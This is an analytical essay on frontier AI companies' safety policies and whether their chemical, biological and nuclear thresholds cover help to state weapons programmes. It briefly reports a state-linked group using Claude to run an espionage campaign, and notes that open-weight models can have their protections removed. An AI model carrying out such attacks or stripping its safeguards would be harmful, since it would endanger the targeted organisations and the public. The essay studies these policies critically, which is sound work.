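The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April and was apparently still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to its announcement. The table also covers the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the science rather than a policy, but more than 30 governments back it.

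| | Date | Weapons covered | Attacker assumed | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | July 2026 | Chemical, biological | People with basic technical training; well-funded teams | No threshold |
| **OpenAI** | April 2025 | Chemical, biological | Novices; experts | Under research, no threshold |
| **Google DeepMind** | September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Covered with the others |
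| **Meta** | February 2025 | Chemical, biological | People of low, moderate and high skill | Not covered |
| **International AI Safety Report 2026** | February 2026 | Chemical, biological | Mainly novices | No chapter |

None of the four companies names a state in its weapons thresholds. Only Google DeepMind's threshold covers nuclear weapons, which it groups with chemical, biological and radiological ones. That threshold concerns actors with "low to medium" resources, which could describe a terrorist cell or, at a stretch, a poor government, but hardly a national programme with thousands of staff.

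The Google DeepMind and Meta texts are older than Anthropic's, and companies revise these documents often; Anthropic has issued five versions in 2026 alone. The evidence is firmer for Anthropic and OpenAI because their successive versions show what each company added and removed.

### A state threshold that lasted eleven months

Anthropic once named state programmes in its risk thresholds. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from 31 March, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic (2026) confirms in its change log that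 version 2.1 introduced CBRN-4.

Anthropic gave three examples of such help: designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, and removing technical barriers. The threshold fitted a state new to nuclear weapons well, because "moderately resourced" excludes the largest nuclear powers, and a good adviser might have sped up existing work in Iraq or Pakistan.

Anthropic never published what the threshold would require. It expected to need ASL-4, the fourth of its "AI Safety Levels" of protection, and promised details in a later update. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 repeated the promise, but version 3.0 of the policy replaced the whole scheme on 24 February 2026.

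The new version covered only chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for novices stayed much the same, but the weapon now had to have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for significantly helping attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, labels the two thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones.

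Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying it wanted to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop and use a new weapon. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist. The weapon now only has to be capable of as much damage as COVID-19, which is less than before, but the model seems to have to provide more help.

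Anthropic uses "well-resourced team" to mean something like a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned doctorates at top universities. It chose this example to be realistic about actual attackers. The description is much closer to Aum Shinrikyo than to the Soviet biological programme or Pakistan's nuclear one. A government could easily put together such a team, so the threshold doesn't exclude states. But it no longer covers the help AI gives an organisation with a national industry behind it.

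The next table applies the old and new wording to four cases. These are readings of the text, not Anthropic's own rulings.

| What a model helps someone do | Threshold in 2025 | Threshold in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A science graduate makes a known pathogen that could cause a catastrophe | CBRN-3 | CB-1 |
| A well-funded team develops a new pathogen without a leading specialist | Probably CBRN-4 | CB-2 |
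| A newcomer state gets an enrichment plant working years sooner | CBRN-4 | No weapons threshold |
| A state laboratory learns to produce a known biological agent years sooner | CBRN-4 | Probably none |

The last case resembles the delay at the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk. CB-1 does not cover professional staff as skilled as the plant's, and the weapon is not new enough for CB-2. When Anthropic dropped CBRN-4, it therefore removed coverage of both nuclear weapons and help for state biological programmes with existing weapons.

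Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Yet according to MCNAIR, Anthropic judged that even the next model falls short of CB-2, the only threshold written for skilled teams. A model can therefore help such teams a good deal without reaching that threshold.

States still appear in one part of the current policy, on the automation of research. Anthropic lists weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself among the fields where very fast progress could upset the balance of power. If AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in such a field, Anthropic thinks developers should have to show that no users, even those backed by leading states, have become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

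A nuclear programme could fall under that description, but for now Anthropic plans to test only for the automation of AI research, because it considers AI research easier to assess than the other fields and able to speed up all the other threats. The bar is also very high for a newcomer state, which may have no top-tier team to accelerate. An AI system might save an ordinary group of engineers several years of work well before it could replace the world's best weapons laboratory.

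### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI lowered the priority of nuclear risk in its Preparedness Framework but did not remove it. In the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as a single category. In the April 2025 version, it kept biological and chemical weapons as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of research categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the research categories as areas where the company is still developing threat models and tests.

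For a tracked category, OpenAI measures each major new model against set thresholds, and does not release a model that reaches a threshold until it has adequate protections. A research category has no such thresholds, but OpenAI promises to study the risk, work on ways to measure it and publish summaries where feasible. If nuclear risk becomes serious, OpenAI plans to strengthen protections in consultation with the US government.

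OpenAI's description of nuclear risk fits a newcomer state better than any current weapons threshold does. It covers AI that could enable or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without detection. "Access" suggests theft, but "development" without detection describes a government hiding a nuclear programme. By contrast, OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices and lists terrorism by non-state actors as the harm.

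OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's list of research categories does not record which of these nuclear risk fails, so the following is a guess at how a secret state programme would do:

- **Plausible:** Probably yes. Allison and Herzog describe a route from AI advice to faster enrichment.
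- **Measurable:** Hardly. Governments classify much of what a tester would need to know.
- **Severe:** Yes. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** Arguable. States built nuclear weapons long before AI could help, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if a different actor could achieve it, or at a different cost.
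- **Immediate or irremediable:** Arguable. Other governments may have years to stop a programme, but no remedy exists once someone uses the weapon.

The main obstacle is probably measurement. OpenAI says its research categories either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or matter because they could undermine protections against other risks, and only the first reason applies to nuclear weapons.

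A company that ranks risks partly by how well it can measure them may rank a risk lower without believing it is smaller. Anthropic made a similar choice when it tested for automated AI research but not automated weapons development. A state nuclear programme is about as hard to test for as any risk on these lists. These choices are the best evidence in the policies for a bias in testing, which could exist even if nobody at the companies thinks that terrorists matter more.

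OpenAI may soon change its list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, after an unreleased model called Astra neared the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. The immediate reason for the rewrite is hacking by AI systems, not weapons programmes.

OpenAI has proposed that outside auditors check its tests for chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, according to a Russian news article, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). The auditors would also check how well OpenAI's protections block dangerous requests about hacking and biological weapons. The article mentions no audit of tests for nuclear threats, so outside audits may largely repeat the companies' own choices about which risks to test for.

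### What secrecy can explain

Companies may do more nuclear testing than they disclose. Anthropic let US government specialists probe Claude for a year and did not publish what they found, and OpenAI's framework mentions the difficulty of handling classified information. Announcing exactly where a model helps with nuclear work would also inform people seeking that help. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that nobody is testing.

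Secrecy is a much worse explanation for the lack of a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic published a threshold for state CBRN programmes without revealing anything that would help such a programme, and OpenAI still publishes a definition of nuclear risk. A company could publish a threshold and keep its test results secret. It could also report only whether a model had crossed it, although outsiders would then have to take the company's word.

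Anthropic also describes its policy as covering its most central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Leaving a risk out therefore suggests a lower priority, but Anthropic may still have protections against it. Other documents contain further rules, and Anthropic built its classifier for nuclear conversations outside this policy's thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also turned on protections that covered some nuclear and radiological tasks. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes that step as a precaution, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

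A change in Anthropic's policy makes it harder to challenge the omission of a threat. Under the 2025 policy, a full assessment had to make a compelling case that the company was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Anthropic now promises to explain in its regular risk reports how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. Those reports could explain why state nuclear programmes no longer qualify, but explaining the criteria is less demanding than making the case that nothing important is missing.

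### Why a developer might put terrorists first

A company can have good reasons to focus on terrorists first even if states gain more from its models. Anthropic argued in 2025 that helping people with basic training could greatly increase the number able to cause mass casualties, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. Helping a government that already has experts adds few new actors by comparison.

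Established nuclear powers also have their own scientists, and some can train their own AI models, so refusing to answer their questions would make little difference. Refusal may matter more for newcomer states. Many could not train a leading model, and they may have competent engineers but lack the specialists a weapons programme needs. Iraq fits that description, though Libya does not.

Another argument is that other governments can deter and inspect states. A government has cities, trade and alliances to lose, whereas someone planning to die in an attack has little to fear from punishment. A nuclear programme also needs large facilities that inspectors or satellites may find. On this view, it is sensible for AI companies to focus on anonymous users and leave states to other governments.

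AI companies can leave state nuclear programmes to governments and international inspectors only if those bodies keep up with the programmes. They failed to do so in Iraq, and AI might make later programmes easier to hide. Governments also need to know what the models can do before they can plan for a country that uses them to start a nuclear programme. Leaving state programmes to inspectors makes even less sense for biological weapons, because the treaty that bans them has no inspectors.

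The Frontier Model Forum comes close to endorsing this division for nuclear weapons. It points out that dangerous nuclear knowledge is hard to separate from the security of particular sites, and suggests that improving site security may matter more than testing models. This is persuasive for theft, but better site security won't stop a state from using an AI system to fix its own enrichment plant.

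### State users and open models

The last argument for focusing on terrorism is that a developer's controls restrict the public more than governments. A well-funded intelligence service can open false accounts, steal a model or use one from another country. It might also avoid a foreign company's product because the company can read what the service asks.

Some state users have taken that risk. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. China has strong AI models of its own, so a state-linked group may use an American product even when it has an alternative.

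The GTG-1002 case involved computer hacking, not nuclear work. Hackers need a tool for a short campaign and can abandon their accounts if noticed, whereas a secret nuclear programme would have to trust a foreign company for years with questions that could reveal its existence. A careful government would probably not take that risk, although individual engineers are not always as careful as their governments.

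Anthropic also caught the group, closed its accounts and warned its victims. The episode therefore supports both sides, since it shows that state-linked users sometimes need watching and that a company can catch at least some of them. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many others the companies have missed.

A government trying to hide a weapons programme runs less risk of exposure if it uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no company sees its questions. It can also remove many of the models' protections. By recent estimates, these models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, although the lag in test scores may not match the lag in how well they help with a particular engineering problem.

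A four-month wait for open models to catch up with closed ones is about 3 percent of the length of a ten-year nuclear programme. Even perfect controls on closed models would therefore do little to slow a government willing to wait, unless open models stopped improving. This is a serious objection to a state threshold whose only purpose is to block state users.

The same objection applies to controls aimed at terrorists, because they can download open models too. But delay is more likely to put terrorists off than states. On Righetti's estimates, most lone attackers would give up within three months, so a delay of four months might discourage many of them. It would also give governments and sellers of biological supplies a little longer to prepare whenever AI improved. The short lag makes controls less valuable against everyone, but probably least valuable against states.

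However, developers test models for reasons other than blocking users. If a closed model can help engineers get a difficult plant working, an open one may be able to do so a few months later. A test for help to state programmes would therefore be a useful warning to inspectors and intelligence services, even if every state used open models.

### Does the lone attacker crowd out everyone else?

Some critics think the whole field fixates on one person trying to start a pandemic and so examines states and organised terrorist groups too little. They blame a lack of shared knowledge as well as a lack of imagination. AI companies do not have the classified intelligence they need to judge which attackers to worry about, while governments do not fully understand the models and cannot see how people use them. Bajema and Zarka make a milder version of this complaint when they warn that the focus on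 biology may hide nuclear and chemical risks.

The policies give these critics some support. The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern help to novices. Anthropic strengthened its protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that a model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. No developer has publicly activated protections because of what a model could do for a state programme.

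The critics also object that tests for help with a pandemic virus are weak evidence of a model's ability to help with other weapons, because the technical steps are different. OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators for its combined chemical and biological category, and gives them priority because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. If these tests are a doubtful guide to help with chemical weapons, they are a worse guide to help with an enrichment plant. They might still give a rough warning, since a model that gets better at finding faults in one kind of work will often get better at finding them in another.

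But the critics object to more than the neglect of state nuclear programmes. Their main examples are chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people, and their most detailed worry is a "rogue actor" who practises with a simpler weapon before trying a worse one. Addressing these concerns would mean more tests aimed at terrorists and could leave newcomer states as neglected as they are now.

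It is also unclear whether policies leave out state programmes because they focus on lone attackers. Anthropic's policy had thresholds for both for most of 2025. The company removed the state threshold in a wider rewrite that also replaced its fixed lists of protections, and the policy's short note on that rewrite gives no reason for narrowing the list of weapons. Lone attackers may have drawn attention away from states, as the critics argue, but the company may instead have found testing difficult, judged the risk small, or believed that governments should handle it.

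### How much a developer could prevent

Even if states gain the most from AI, a developer's protections might do more good against terrorists. The harm that a developer can prevent is roughly

size of the risk × share of it that depends on the developer's model × share of those attempts the protections stop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of the risk from novices depends on the developer's model and that the developer's protections prevent 90 percent of that share. The protections would then remove 72 percent of the risk from novices. If only 20 percent of the risk from state programmes depends on the model, and the protections prevent a fifth of that share, they would remove 4 percent of the risk from states. The risk from states would have to be 18 times as large as the risk from novices for the same protections to prevent as much harm.

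That result depends heavily on the guesses. If half of the state risk depended on the model and the protections stopped half of that part, they would remove 25 percent of the state risk. The state risk would then have to be only about three times as large. GTG-1002 is a reason to think that the share of states using commercial models is not close to zero, though for secret nuclear work it is probably not very high, because states can use open-weight models instead.

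The calculation leaves out one benefit of watching for state users. A suspicious set of questions could alert a government to a nuclear programme it didn't know about, and fear of detection might push the programme towards worse tools. It is uncertain how often programmes would be detected this way, because ordinary engineering questions may not look suspicious.

It also treats all protections as equally strong, but Anthropic's firm plans offer less protection against the best-equipped attackers than its recommendations do. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make misuse and theft difficult even for attackers with plenty of money and staff. For theft, this would probably mean the fourth of RAND's five security levels. On its own, Anthropic plans only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. When Anthropic set out the ASL-3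 protections in 2025, it intended them to stop misuse and theft by non-state attackers.

Anthropic doesn't promise more because a company that paused alone could let less careful rivals take the lead. This may be right, but the attacker Anthropic describes is still different from the one it has firmly committed to stop. A threshold that named state nuclear programmes could have the same problem, since no developer has yet shown that it can keep out a determined government.

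A developer's promise to test its model may be more useful than a promise to block states from using it. The developer could ask government specialists with security clearance to measure how much the model speeds up industrial troubleshooting for a competent team, and agree in advance who would receive the results. Inspectors could then judge whether to expect shorter nuclear programmes or smaller sites. The developer would not have to publish anything secret or claim that its protections could keep a state out.
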